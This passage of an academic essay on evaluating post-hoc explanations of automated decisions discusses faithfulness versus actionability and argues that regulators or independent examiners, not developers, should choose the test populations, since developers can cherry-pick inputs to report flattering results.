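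Herrewijnen and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability a complement to faithfulness. The quoted claim is too strong for texts like V3's arguments, which people can use to think about the question itself. It is right for an applicant who asks why the model rejected her, because advice based on the wrong reason could waste her time. An evaluation therefore has to establish whether a text is meant as an argument about the case or as an account of the model's decision, because only the account needs to be faithful.

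### Who chooses the neighbourhood

In the care home example, the same explanation had an error rate of 0%, 2%, 5% or 100%, depending on the applicants tested. A developer who wanted a good result could test only applicants in work and truthfully report no errors in 300 tests. The developer could also keep the average error low by including only a few applicants returning after a long break. A flattering result could also be unintentional. Hong and Roth found that how researchers construct the comparison questions affects how useful an explanation appears.

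In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider cases where the company explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests. The company can choose the explanation method, the width of LIME's neighbourhood, the distance measure and the data used for comparison. In one constructed example, comparing a person with the whole dataset instead of their own group moved almost all of the SHAP score from one feature to another. On a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

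They conclude that an examiner who can run the model should design her own tests of its decisions and ignore the company's explanations. This is good advice for detecting discrimination. In the care home example, such tests could uncover the rule about career breaks regardless of the company's explanations. But they would not show whether applicants were receiving accurate reasons, which the examiner may also need to know if the law requires accurate reasons.

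Users have the best claim to decide which question the evaluation should answer. Han and colleagues recommended fitting an explanation to the neighbourhood the user specifies. For example, a woman returning to work would want to know about people like her. But most users can't tell which features affect the model's decision, so they may not think to ask about those features.

A regulator can require tests that neither side would choose, such as tests on small groups or on people close to the decision boundary. But the legal setting does not determine every detail. A US bank proposed choosing the reasons it gives for refusing credit by ranking notices of a fixed length by their average score on a version of SHAP. *Navigating Disagreement* examines this procedure and finds that the purpose of the notices justifies some of its choices and leaves others open. A regulator's test can also lose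 its value if developers know the exact inputs, because they can tune their systems to pass it. Hase and Potts found that large gains on one kind of hint hardly carried over to another.

When interests conflict, the developer should not be the only one to choose the neighbourhood. The regulator or an independent examiner could publish the rule for drawing inputs and draw them only after the developer has finalised the system. If the developer objects that some inputs are unrealistic, the examiner could report the results with and without them. In the care home example, the explanation would get a perfect score if people returning to work were excluded, and including them would show whom it misleads.
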